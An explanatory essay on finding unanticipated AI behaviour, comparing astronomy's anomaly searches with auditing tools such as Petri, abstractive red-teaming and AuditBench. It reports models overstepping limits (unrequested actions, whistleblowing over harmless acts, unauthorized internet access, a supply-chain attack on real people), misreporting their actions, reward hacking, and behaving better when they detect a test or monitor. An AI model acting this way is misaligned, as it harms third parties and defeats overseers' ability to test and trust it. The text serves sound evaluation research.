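What follows is a proposal for applying Astronomaly's method to AI transcripts, with invented numbers. Take the earlier collection of 10,000 transcripts with 50 actions each, in which an agent left notes for its successor 40 times. The auditors would proceed as follows:

1. Summarize each action, turn the summary into features, and rank all 500,000 actions by unusualness or by difference from other models.
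2. Show a reviewer the top 20, with enough surrounding text to understand them.
3. Have the reviewer score each from 0 to 5, where 5 means "I know of no test for this" and 0 means an artifact or something familiar.
4. Re-rank the remaining actions with Astronomaly's formula and repeat.

Suppose the first 20 include several crashed tools, which get a 0, and one note to a successor, which gets a 5. Three of the actions that the reviewer hasn't seen might then change as follows:

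| Unseen action | Outlier score | Distance to nearest labeled action | Predicted score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another crashed tool | 0.90 | half the average | 0 | 0.57 |
| Another note | 0.70 | almost zero | 5 | 0.67 |
| Something unlike either | 0.65 | twice the average | 2 | 0.65 |

The crashed tool drops from first place to last, and the second note moves to the top. The unexplored action keeps its score despite its mediocre prediction, so the reviewer still has a good chance of seeing it.

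This works only if the summaries capture what makes the notes odd. Otherwise the reviewer might never see the first note, and even if they did, scoring it a 5 would teach the program nothing useful.

Labeling would also be much slower than in astronomy. Etsebeth could judge a galaxy in a second or two, whereas an action in a transcript might take five minutes to understand. A hundred labels would take more than eight hours, so auditors would have about as many labels as in Sreejith and Nichol's comparison, where some programs learned quickly and others hardly at all.

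To keep the search from narrowing, the auditors could reserve four places in every batch of 20 for actions chosen at random. They should also stop rewarding a behavior once they understand it. After three or four notes on a behavior, the reviewer can describe it well enough for a judge to count the remaining cases, and should give any further notes on it a 0.

Auditors could test the proposal by giving one reviewer this loop and another a static ranking of the same actions, with equal time. They should count how many kinds of behavior each reviewer finds that no existing test covered. If they counted individual actions instead, the loop could score 40 for the notes alone, even though the notes show only one new kind of behavior.

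## Open-ended investigation by auditing agents

The labeling loop searches transcripts that already exist, so it can find a note to a successor only if some agent has already left one. AI auditors can also produce new transcripts by putting a target model in a situation nobody has tried, watching what it does, and running the situation again with one detail changed. Astronomers mostly have to wait for the events they want to observe. Bell recorded receiver noise for weeks before she got a string of pulses, and nobody can restart the quasar in IC 2497 to watch it fade again.

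The drawback of this freedom is that an auditor who builds a situation may partly cause what happens in it, and the target model may detect that the situation was constructed. Bell, by contrast, could rule out her telescope as the source of the pulses, and the pulsar would have kept pulsing whether or not she recorded it.

### How Petri works

Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, is an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. It uses an auditing agent, a target model and a judge, and works as follows:

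1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes in plain language a situation or behavior to explore. In one example, the researcher wants to know whether a model would blackmail someone to protect its goals, and casts it as "Alex", an agent that oversees email at a fictional company.
2. The auditing agent makes a plan. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts) and invents tools for it, such as one for reading email.
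3. The auditing agent plays everyone and everything else in the scenario. It writes the user's messages, and when the target calls a tool, it makes up the result.
4. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditing agent can roll it back to an earlier point and try something else. It can also write the first words of the target's reply and let the target continue.
5. The judge scores the finished transcript on several dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy, and researchers read the ones that look most worrying.

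To run the same test by hand, a researcher would have to write the fake emails, build the tools and read all the transcripts. With Petri, trying out an idea takes minutes of the researcher's time.

Rolling back makes rare behavior easier to find, because the target keeps no memory of the deleted turns. Suppose a model does something strange in 5 percent of attempts at a certain point in a conversation. If the auditing agent returns to that point 20 times, it has a 64 percent chance of seeing the behavior at least once. Because the agent can retry like this, a Petri result isn't an estimate of how often users would see the behavior. Bloom, which measures a single named behavior, comes closer to such an estimate.

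### Clean water and sugar

In Petri's first published run, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds. The seeds covered familiar worries, such as models deceiving users, encouraging delusions or resisting shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behavior, slightly below GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional", partly because 111 scenarios can't cover many unusual cases.

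The run's most surprising result concerned whistleblowing. The auditing agent placed the target inside a fictional organization and gave it a routine task, such as summarizing documents for a meeting, with evidence of wrongdoing hidden among the files. Some models tried to report the wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. Anthropic had already described this behavior in an earlier model's system card, the document a developer publishes about its tests of a new model, so whistleblowing was a known unknown. But models sometimes also tried to report an organization for acts that the scenario explicitly made harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy.

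The researchers then removed one element of the scenario at a time and compared the whistleblowing scores. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the original version, at about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 scored about 0.25, but dropped below 0.05 when its instructions no longer encouraged it to act independently. Whistleblowing also became less common when the organization's leaders weren't involved or the acts were harmless.

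Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. The experiment fits this explanation, since a model that cared only about harm would have no reason to report sugar in candy. But the model may instead have misread the scenario, because everything else in it pointed to a cover-up. Testing more variations could help distinguish these explanations. Auditors can create those variations themselves, while an astronomer with a strange galaxy would have to find another that differed in the right way.

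### Later versions and system cards

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. New scenarios included several agents colluding and a model that could call on another model with no safety training. The researchers ran every seed with two different auditing agents, which produced 362 transcripts per target, and had three judges score each transcript. The update also included changes to make the scenarios more realistic.

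The researchers read the transcripts behind Grok 4's high score for deceiving users and found that it would often take some action without being asked, then misrepresent it when questioned. The judge scored unrequested actions and deception separately, so the researchers could not have learned from either score alone that the two tended to occur together.

Anthropic warns against reading much into the absolute scores, which depend on the mix of seeds. If researchers doubled the share of seeds that tend to elicit lies, a model's average score for deception would probably rise even though the model hadn't changed. Comparisons between models on the same seeds are more meaningful.

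Anthropic's own system cards rely on a larger version, the automated behavioral audit. According to a summary titled *Automated Behavioral Audit*, the company runs 2,300 sessions on each model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and a judge scores each session on roughly 30 dimensions. The card for Claude Mythos Preview also has a section on external comparisons using Petri.

In the autumn 2026 cards, the audit mainly compares each model with its predecessors. The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a slight regression in overall misaligned behavior relative to one of the company's Opus models. The audit is one of many chapters in the November card for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists others on impossible tasks, escapes from restricted environments and tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI also uses auditing agents, alongside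 fixed tests and monitoring during training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

### Searching for the prompts that go wrong

Many failures occur without an elaborate scenario. Transluce, the maker of Docent, has trained agents to find ordinary-seeming prompts that lead a model to fail in unexpected ways. Training such an agent generally means rewarding it when the target's answer shows a failure and the prompt still looks like something a person might write. Without the second condition, the agent would tend to learn prompts that no ordinary user would type. Unlike a Petri auditor, which works from its instructions, a trained agent also learns what tends to work from thousands of earlier attempts.

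A single prompt that leads to a bad answer is of limited use, because other users may never write exactly the same words. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for whole categories of requests that lead to bad answers. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) One category is requests in Chinese about family roles.

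In this method, one model writes descriptions of categories, and another writes realistic requests within each category. Both were trained on public collections of real conversations. The target model answers the requests, and a judge model scores how badly each answer violates a chosen principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist." A filter checks how explicitly each request asks for bad behavior, so that the search favors surprising violations. The category's score combines the scores of its requests.

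With 100 attributes, such as language, topic and format, there would be 161,700 combinations of three, far too many to try them all. Rahn and colleagues used two methods to search such categories. One uses reinforcement learning to train the category writer to propose higher-scoring categories. The other keeps a pool of the worst requests found so far, asks a language model what they have in common, and turns the answer into a new category. It then tries requests from related and random categories to improve the pool. With the same number of requests, both methods found higher-scoring categories than random sampling did, and the pool method tended to find them faster.

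The team applied the search to seven models and 12 principles. One model, asked to predict the course of technology, replied that AI would come to rule humanity. It was far more likely to give this answer when the request was in Chinese and asked for a numbered list. Another model, asked about the disadvantages of Paris, warned a traveler about "aggressive migrants". A third offered a woman planning a graduation party a list of joke course titles that began with sexist ones. A person writing tests might include questions about AI taking over, but would have little reason to combine Chinese, technology forecasts and numbered lists.

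### How open-ended are these searches?

An auditing agent can improvise, but people usually decide beforehand what it should look for. Petri automates most of the elicitation and evaluation but leaves most of the ideation to the person who writes the seeds. According to Anthropic's advice to seed writers, its researchers spend most of their time listing possible behaviors and scenarios, drawing on real incidents, other people's research and conversations with colleagues.

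The judge's scoring dimensions narrow the search again. If the target does something unexpected, the auditing agent may well follow it up, since its messages aren't scripted. But the judge may still score the transcript low on every dimension, and researchers who read only the highest-scoring transcripts would never see it.

Abstractive red-teaming is open-ended in a different way, because people have anticipated the behavior but not the kind of request that brings it out, as in the earlier case of dangerous medical advice that extends to home repairs. A developer who knows the category of request can fix the problem. But a search for violations of 12 principles would not report Elias Thorne or the goblins, because they violate none of them.

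Researchers can loosen these restrictions by using a vague seed, such as "explore what this agent does when left alone", and adding a judge dimension for anything strange. The whistleblowing result shows that even a specific seed can lead to an unexpected discovery if people vary it and read the transcripts. Petri keeps full transcripts, so auditors could also ignore the judge's scores and rank the recorded actions by how unusual they are, or compare them with another model's.

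But an auditing agent given a vague seed has to think of situations itself and, like a judge, it probably shares the expectations of the people whose text it learned from. A search that starts from 1,000 vague seeds might therefore try the same few popular ideas over and over, and nobody would notice from the number of sessions alone.

### What the auditing agent has been told

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) showed how much the auditor's starting information matters. The researchers gave Petri's auditing agent extra material and checked whether the target's scores changed. They tested for harmful compliance, sycophancy and reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it satisfies the letter of a task without doing what the task was for, in this case by using workarounds to complete programming tasks that could not be completed honestly.

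Some auditing agents could browse the codebase of a real software project for inspiration. Others could read transcripts of the same target model on a benchmark for a similar behavior, with labels showing which transcripts contained that behavior. A control group got neither. The team expected the transcripts to help, since an auditor could learn from them what had worked on this target before.

For each behavior, the team tried two auditing agents on two targets, with about 20 audits per combination. Three judges scored each audit from 1 to 10, and the team averaged their scores. The results for reward hacking were as follows:

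| Auditing agent and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

In the bottom row, the same model in the same kind of test looked either almost free of reward hacking or very prone to it, depending on what its auditor had read. The choice of auditor also mattered. When the auditor had no extra material, Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor and 4.8 with another copy of Grok 4.5.

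Slater and colleagues also estimated how each resource changed the odds that an audit would score above any given level. Across all four pairs, the transcripts multiplied the odds by 24.7, while the codebase multiplied them by 0.28. If 10 percent of audits scored above some level without extra material, about 73 percent would do so with the transcripts and about 3 percent with the codebase. Neither resource had a consistent effect on sycophancy or harmful compliance.

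Most of the increase remained when the team reran the audits without the transcripts, leaving the auditors with the other material they had originally received, the abstract of the benchmark's paper. The abstract described the behavior and how the benchmark brings it out. Studying the transcripts for the target's weaknesses seemed to add a little, mainly in audits of Grok 4.5.

So the auditors had mostly benefited from a better description of what to look for. This is encouraging for anyone testing a known behavior, because a good paragraph of description takes little effort to write. An open search can't rely on one, because the behavior hasn't been described yet. Without that paragraph, the GPT-5.6 auditors found almost no reward hacking in models that evidently do it under the right conditions. An auditor that finds little may therefore have the wrong idea of where to look.

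The team also repeated the experiment with another study's seeds, which described reward hacking in different terms. With the team's own judges, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, but a library of codebases still lowered them in three of the four pairs. With the other study's yes-or-no grading, neither effect was clear. The results cover only programming tasks and a few models, so the exact numbers may not apply to other audits. Still, anyone who plans to publish a Petri score should first try several auditors and wordings.

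It is less clear why the codebase lowered the scores. The codebase may have tied the auditor to a particular project, leaving it less free to invent a tempting task. Alternatively, the target may have behaved better because the task looked real. The judges' realism ratings rose noticeably only in the two pairs with Grok 4.5 as auditor, which were also the pairs where reward hacking fell sharply. That fits the second explanation, but both changes could also have happened because the auditor wrote different tasks.

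### Models that notice the test

Unlike a star observed through a telescope, a language model may change its behavior if it recognizes a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested. In Petri's first run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often speculated that it was being tested, which made its low misalignment score hard to interpret.

Since then it has become hard to test the strongest models without them questioning whether they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

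A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, or believe it without acting differently. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring an effect on behavior. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity went through the transcripts of the automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 percent of transcripts reached that level, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Cheema objects that the card doesn't estimate how the choices changed, or even whether they became better or worse. The objection is fair, because without that information readers can't tell whether the audit made the model look too safe or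 too dangerous.

A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did measure the direction for one behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. In a programming environment that offered a tempting shortcut, Fable 5.2 cheated 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the same line, the previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose the added line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests.

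If the result holds more widely, ordinary audits could badly underestimate how often a model cheats. Suppose that merely suspecting a test has the same effect as that line, and that the model suspects a test in 90 percent of audits but never in real use. It would then cheat about 10 percent of the time in audits and 34 percent of the time in real use.

Awareness can also make behavior worse. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked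 directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even if the model seemed to think it was in a simulation. A model that uses this belief to excuse bad behavior in a test may do the same outside one, as Mythos 5 did. Good behavior is weaker evidence when the model could recognize the test, since it may have behaved well because it was being tested.

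### Making tests more realistic

One response is to remove the clues that reveal a test. Following earlier work at UK AISI, Anthropic distinguishes clues that come from the task from those that come from the environment. A task that gives the model unusual authority and access to secrets may look suspicious, but the test depends on those features. An implausible user or a tool that returns inconsistent results reveals the test without making it more useful.

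Petri 2.0 tries to reduce the second kind of clue in two ways. A realism classifier, which is another language model, checks everything the auditing agent is about to send and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible. The researchers also edited the seeds by hand, adding specific names and places, removing phrases that drew attention to a lack of oversight, and moving temptations to later in the conversation.

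On Claude models, the classifier reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2 percent, the new seeds by 21.7 percent, and both together by 47.3 percent. If the two measures worked independently, the combined drop would be about 51 percent, so they seem to remove largely different clues. About half of the awareness remained, and the researchers counted only cases in which the model said it was in a test. They expect unstated awareness to fall too but have no firm evidence for this.

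Models' unwritten awareness of being tested may be getting more important. 凤凰网 reports that in UK AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Wondering whether a scenario is fake takes much less thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching. A drop in written suspicions could therefore mean that the tests have improved or that models are leaving more of their suspicions unwritten.

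Greater realism can also make results harder to interpret. After the changes made Petri more realistic, several models took fewer unrequested actions. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed or ignored the temptation because it now appeared late and among mundane material, so the lower score was partly an artifact of the changes.

UK AISI built a system on top of Petri that imitates a coding agent's work inside an AI company. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used it to test whether four models would sabotage safety research. The models did little better than chance at telling the system's transcripts from real coding sessions. Testing whether models can tell the difference is a much stronger check than asking a judge to rate realism. Auditors could repeat this check for each new model, and would need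 to, since a model released six months later may notice something that these four missed.

### Reading real conversations instead

Another response is to rely on transcripts from actual use. They contain no invented users or tools, and real users bring situations that no seed writer would think of. By reading ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found the Excel user whose data disappeared and the repeated offers to do the next step. A model can still wrongly suspect that a real conversation is a test, as Mythos 5's mistake about real people shows. But the auditor wants to know about the resulting behavior, because it is what users get.

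Developers can search enormous numbers of records, as Anthropic did after discovering that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. After a fourth incident turned up in that set, the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

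The search is evidence that developers can read this many transcripts. Because the transcripts came from tests and training, it doesn't show whether searching conversations with users would have found the same thing. The search also looked for a known kind of incident. To find unanticipated behavior in 481 million transcripts, the company would need something like the open questions, rankings and comparisons described earlier.

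Auditing agents can fill gaps left by records of real use. A model that hasn't been released has no users, and some situations, such as a model first getting control of a power grid, are too dangerous to wait for. Auditors outside the company usually can't see the records. A transcript also shows what happened only once, with all the causes mixed together, whereas Petri's researchers could replace the wrongdoing in a scenario with something harmless involving clean water and run it again.

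A developer can combine the two by replaying real conversations to a new model before release. Slater and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that uses de-identified conversation transcripts to simulate deployment, and they also suggest giving such transcripts to auditing agents. This works best for ordinary chat, where the new model only has to write the next reply. When an agent takes a different action from the recorded one, the recorded tool results no longer apply, so someone has to simulate new ones, and the agent may notice that they are simulated.

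## Choosing and confirming candidates

A search often returns more candidates than people can investigate, and most are false alarms or already known. Anthropic's scan for signs of internet access, for example, flagged 9.2 million transcripts.

### Why false alarms outnumber real cases

Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains a certain behavior, and auditors run a detector on a million transcripts. The detector catches 90 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other transcripts.

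| | Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With the behavior | 100 | 90 |
| Without it | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Fewer than one in 100 of the flagged transcripts contain the behavior. At five minutes each, one person would need about 840 hours, or 105 working days, to read them all. In general,

share of flagged items that are real = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)),

where p is how common the behavior is, r is the share of real cases the detector catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. When p is tiny, f matters most. A detector that caught every real case would add only ten to the pile, but one with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would remove about 9,000 false ones.

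A second check can have the same effect. Suppose another detector with the same error rates examines the 10,089 flagged transcripts. If its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, it will flag 81 real cases and about 100 false ones, which a person can read in 15 hours. If it makes the same mistakes, it will flag nearly everything and save almost no time. Two detectors built on the same language model may well share mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence, such as a server's record of what the agent did.

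An open search is harder still, because nobody can measure a detector's error rates on a behavior that nobody has described.

### How astronomers ration telescope time

Astronomers often need a spectrum to find out what an object is, and a spectrum takes time on a large telescope. Ishida and colleagues point out that candidates with high anomaly scores are often faulty observations or well-known objects, and following these up wastes some of that time. Astronomers therefore start with checks that don't need a telescope.

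The alert brokers do much of this work. Seven of them receive Rubin's full stream, and a few more take a reduced version from one of the seven, according to the *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper*. A user can give a broker a filter. In an example from Rubin Observatory, an alert passes if the object is brighter than magnitude 21, first appeared less than six days ago and has two earlier detections.

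Brokers also annotate alerts with information that helps people choose among them. *AAS2RTO* (Sedgewick, Gall and colleagues, 2025) describes how three brokers handled alerts from an earlier survey. Fink looks for instrument faults and marks an alert as bad if the images contain known faulty pixels or if two ways of measuring the brightness disagree by more than 0.1 magnitude. Lasair checks catalogs for a known variable star or active black hole at the same position. ALeRCE can sort an object into one of five classes, including "bogus", after a single alert.

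The next check is usually another image. *TiDES* (2025), which plans a large program of supernova spectra, requires an object to stand out from the noise by a factor of five in at least three color filters, over at least two nights. This excludes a cosmic ray that hits the camera once, but also a real flash that has faded by the second night. The rule suits supernovae, which stay visible for weeks, but astronomers have to act on weaker evidence for anything that fades faster.

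In February 2026, astronomers tested the whole process on two nights of Rubin alerts. Soraisam, Avner and colleagues (2026) report in *GOATS* that Rubin generated about one million alerts on the first night and two million on the second. A broker, ANTARES, kept alerts for objects that were very probably real, looked like a point and appeared where the template image showed nothing. If all of an object's detections fell within two hours, its brightness also had to change by at least half a magnitude, which helped remove asteroids missing from the catalogs. The alerts that passed were posted to a chat channel, where people picked objects that were bright enough and visible from the available telescopes.

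The team followed up 18 alerts from 16 objects, or roughly one alert in 170,000, and took spectra of seven. They chose the first target within seven minutes of Rubin's alert and requested the first observation within 21. They could have made the request in eight minutes, but they were still checking other candidates. On the second night they canceled one request because a brighter target needed the same telescope.

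Most of the spectra matched known types of supernova. One object's spectrum had no recognizable features of its own, so astronomers couldn't identify it even with an eight-meter telescope. The filters also favored familiar kinds of object, since they would have rejected a new kind that looked fuzzy or that brightened from something already visible in the template.

An older survey, CRTS, put more weight on novelty. According to *Spectroscopic Classification of Extragalactic Transients from CRTS* (2025), the team generally favored objects that were new and probably still brightening, or that stayed bright for a long time. Because they wanted to understand extreme objects, they gave lower priority to Type Ia supernovae, which several other surveys were already observing. Even so, they found far more objects than they had time to observe.

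### A published rule for choosing targets

Sedgewick and colleagues wrote a program that ranks targets for a 1.5-meter Danish telescope in Chile. It gives each candidate a score,

S = base score × x₁ × x₂ × x₃ × …,

where each x measures one reason to observe the candidate now. The base score is normally 1. In their example, the aim is to take spectra of Type Ia supernovae at peak brightness, and the factors are as follows:

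- Brightness: 10^(0.5 × (18.5 − m)), where m is the latest magnitude. This gives 1 at the telescope's limit of 18.5 and 10 at magnitude 16.5.
- Nearness to the peak: 30 at the predicted peak, about 18 a day before or after it, and 0.33 three days away.
- Rising: the share of measurements that are brighter than the one before.
- Age: 1 for the first 20 days, then falling almost to zero by day 30.
- Height in the sky: close to 1 overhead and 0.5 at 30 degrees above the horizon.

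Suppose supernova A has a magnitude of 16.5, is three days past its peak, and was rising in half of its measurements. Supernova B has a magnitude of 17.5, is at its peak, and was rising in 90 percent of its measurements. If both are young and equally high in the sky, then before the height factor is applied, A scores 10 × 0.33 × 0.5, or about 1.7, and B scores 3.2 × 30 × 0.9, or about 85. The telescope should observe B first, even though it is less than half as bright. Because the factors are multiplied, a very low value for one can give a candidate a low score even if it does well on the others.

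The program excludes a supernova that is too faint or too low in the sky, but keeps checking whether that has changed. It permanently rejects one that is more than 30 days old. To save computing time, it calculates the simple factors first and fits its model of how supernovae brighten and fade only to the candidates that remain.

Sedgewick and colleagues designed this example for known unknowns, and it would probably give a strange object a low score. The predicted peak comes from a model of Type Ia supernovae. An object that the model can't fit gets a 1 for nearness to the peak, while an ordinary supernova at its peak gets a 30. Auditors could also multiply factors and distinguish between excluding and rejecting, but they would need to add a factor that gives strange behavior a higher score.

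### SAURON, a discovery without an explanation

SAURON, an odd radio source that Astronomaly found, shows how much follow-up can establish about an object that fits no known type. In *A unique, ring-like radio source with quadrilateral structure detected with machine learning*, Lochner, Rudnick and colleagues (2022) searched about 720,000 sources in images of 115 galaxy clusters from MeerKAT, a South African radio telescope. They kept the sources with a complicated shape, which left 6,047 after some technical failures, and ranked them with an isolation forest. They scored the top 200 by hand for how interesting they looked, and Astronomaly re-ranked the rest. SAURON was in the top 1.2 percent of the unlabeled sources, or roughly the first 70. Many people had already worked with the survey without spotting it.

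SAURON is a ring of radio emission with four brighter patches on it, two "ears" at the sides and a faint envelope around it. The team first reprocessed the telescope's data to get a clearer image, and the ring was still there. This made a processing fault less likely, though observing it with a second telescope, like the one that confirmed the first pulsar, would have been a stronger check.

Lochner and colleagues then asked whether the ring and patches might be unrelated objects that happened to line up. The galaxies visible within the ring did not convincingly match the positions of the patches, and those galaxies lay at different distances from one another. The ring and patches also lost brightness toward higher frequencies at a similar rate, faster than the survey average. The researchers concluded that the ring and patches were very probably parts of one object.

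A galaxy near the center of the ring is the likely host. The area has 1,522 galaxies per square degree of at least a certain brightness, and a circle with a radius of 10 arcseconds covers about 0.000024 of a square degree, so there is a 3.7 percent chance that such a galaxy would lie this close to the center by accident. That chance is low but not negligible. The team used the galaxy's distance to work out the ring's size (about 570,000 light-years across) and its power, so both figures are wrong if the galaxy isn't the host.

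The team also compared SAURON with known objects. It closely resembles the odd radio circles that astronomers had recently discovered with another telescope, particularly the first, which has the same measured radio brightness and lies at nearly the same distance. But the radio waves from SAURON's bright patches are much less polarized than those from the rest of its ring, which suggests that a different process produced them. The team found no such pattern in the first odd radio circle.

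They considered three main explanations:

- A burst of star formation drove a shock wave outward.
- The object is an ordinary radio galaxy with its jets pointing toward Earth.
- Two supermassive black holes merged.

The probable host gives off no detectable radio waves, which counts against the first two explanations but doesn't rule them out. A merger might explain the four-part structure, because another galaxy that may contain two merging black holes has two pairs of jets at right angles. But a merger doesn't explain the ring or the ears without further assumptions. An X-ray survey found nothing at the host's position, but it was only sensitive enough to rule out a very luminous active black hole.

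Lochner and colleagues asked for lower-frequency radio observations, a new observation with the telescope pointed directly at SAURON, deep X-ray images and detailed simulations. In her later review, Lochner still describes the physics as undetermined. The astronomers don't know what caused the object, but they have good evidence that it is real and unusual, which was enough to publish it.

Many candidates don't get even this much attention. CERN Courier's *A thousand anomalies hiding in plain sight* (2026) reports that 811 of the 1,339 anomalies from the Hubble archive had never appeared in the scientific literature. The researchers released the 43 they couldn't classify so that others could investigate them.

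### Checking a strange transcript

Auditors can apply similar checks to a model, starting with the easiest. First, someone should read the transcript and confirm that it contains what the judge reported. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, had people validate every case of successful cheating before reporting it. The reader can also look for a crashed tool or a broken test environment, and search for an existing test or published report of the same behavior. These steps correspond to an astronomer's checks for instrument faults and known objects.

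The next step is to rerun the same prompt, ideally from the point just before the strange behavior. A language model's output is partly random, so a single failure to repeat the behavior means little. If the behavior occurs in 1 percent of runs, auditors need about 300 reruns for a 95 percent chance of seeing it again. They can often do these in an afternoon, for far less money than a night on a large telescope.

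If the behavior recurs, auditors can change one element at a time, as Petri's researchers did when they replaced the wrongdoing in a scenario with the harmless dumping of clean water. Suppose an agent deletes a log file whenever its instructions mention a deadline, but not when the auditors remove the deadline. The deadline is then a likely trigger, and the auditors can write a test for it.

Running the same prompt on other models helps to locate the cause of a behavior. If only one model shows the behavior, the likely cause is something in that model's training. If every model shows it, the cause may be the test setup or something the models' training had in common. Changing the setup can help distinguish between these two, as when Commit0's maintainers removed the project history and the scores fell.

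The last step is to look for the cause in the training data, as OpenAI did when it traced the goblins to a reward signal. Outsiders usually can't do this because companies rarely publish the data. The best they can do is send the developer the exact prompt, the settings and the rate at which the behavior recurs.

Some of these checks have a deadline, just as astronomers have to observe a supernova before it fades. Once a developer withdraws or updates a model, outsiders can no longer rerun anything on the old version. Auditors should save the complete prompt, the tool results and the model's version as soon as they find a candidate, and do the reruns early if the model will soon be unavailable.

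### One training fault in 11,060 transcripts

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) followed nearly this whole sequence in *AuditBench*. After an auditing agent investigated their 56 models with planted quirks, they had a judge scan 11,060 of the agent's transcripts for behaviors they had not planted.

Only one of the behaviors it flagged proved reproducible. Some models continued past the end of their reply and wrote the user's next message. The team built a detector for this behavior and found it in 20.3 percent of the transcripts. All but five of the 2,240 transcripts the detector flagged came from models trained with KTO, a method that learns from examples of good and bad replies. The original model and those trained without KTO didn't have the problem.

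This narrowed the search to the KTO training data, where the researchers found a bug. In an average of 11.2 percent of the examples, the text to imitate was a user's message instead of an assistant's reply. All of these examples were labeled "good", so training had rewarded the models for writing as the user.

The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all of their experiments. To test the fix, they took the worst-affected kind of model and collected 200 replies to each of 20 prompts, half from conversations that had brought out the problem and half on unrelated topics. The detector flagged 66.3 percent of replies before the fix and 0.6 percent after it. People read the remaining flagged replies and found that they were false alarms. At a 0.6 percent false-alarm rate, the detector would wrongly flag about 6,000 replies in a million.

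The case is strong because every step points to the same cause, and removing that cause removed the behavior, a test astronomers can't run on SAURON. But the researchers had an advantage over most auditors because they had trained the models themselves and could inspect all the training data they had added.

The judge had also flagged other unplanned behaviors. The team tried to reproduce them with about 17,000 new samples across several prompts and models, but the behaviors recurred less than 1 percent of the time. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest these may be "low-probability sampling artifacts" rather than real side effects of the training.

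### Artifact or rare event?

The phrase "sampling artifact" can be misleading. Choosing words at random occasionally leads a model to give a strange reply, but users generally receive replies chosen in the same way. If the test used ordinary settings, the strange reply is something the model really does, though rarely. It is an artifact in the stricter sense if the test caused it, for example by using an unusual degree of randomness or by writing the start of the model's reply.

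A recurrence rate below 1 percent could also mean anything from zero to about 170 occurrences in 17,000 samples. If users make a kind of request a million times a day and a behavior appears in 0.5 percent of the replies, users will see it 5,000 times a day. The samples may also have been too few to catch something rarer. If the team divided them evenly among 17 prompts, a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 replies to one of these prompts would have had about a 90 percent chance of not appearing.

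Sheshadri and colleagues could reasonably set the rare cases aside because they wanted to know whether their training had given the models unintended habits. An auditor who wants to know what harm a model might do should be slower to discard such cases.

Astronomers don't dismiss an event just because it happened only once, since a star explodes once and a microlensing event may never repeat. It is hard to show that such an event took place, so they look for an independent record from another instrument. Auditors can usually tell from a transcript that a behavior occurred, provided the log is complete, but they don't know why it occurred or how likely it is to happen again.

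How much a failure to reproduce a behavior matters depends on the harm the behavior could do. If a model writes one nonsensical sentence about chestnuts and never repeats it, researchers lose little by moving on. But if an agent once tries to attack a stranger's computer, failing to reproduce this in 300 attempts isn't very reassuring, because an agent in wide use may get millions of opportunities to do it again.

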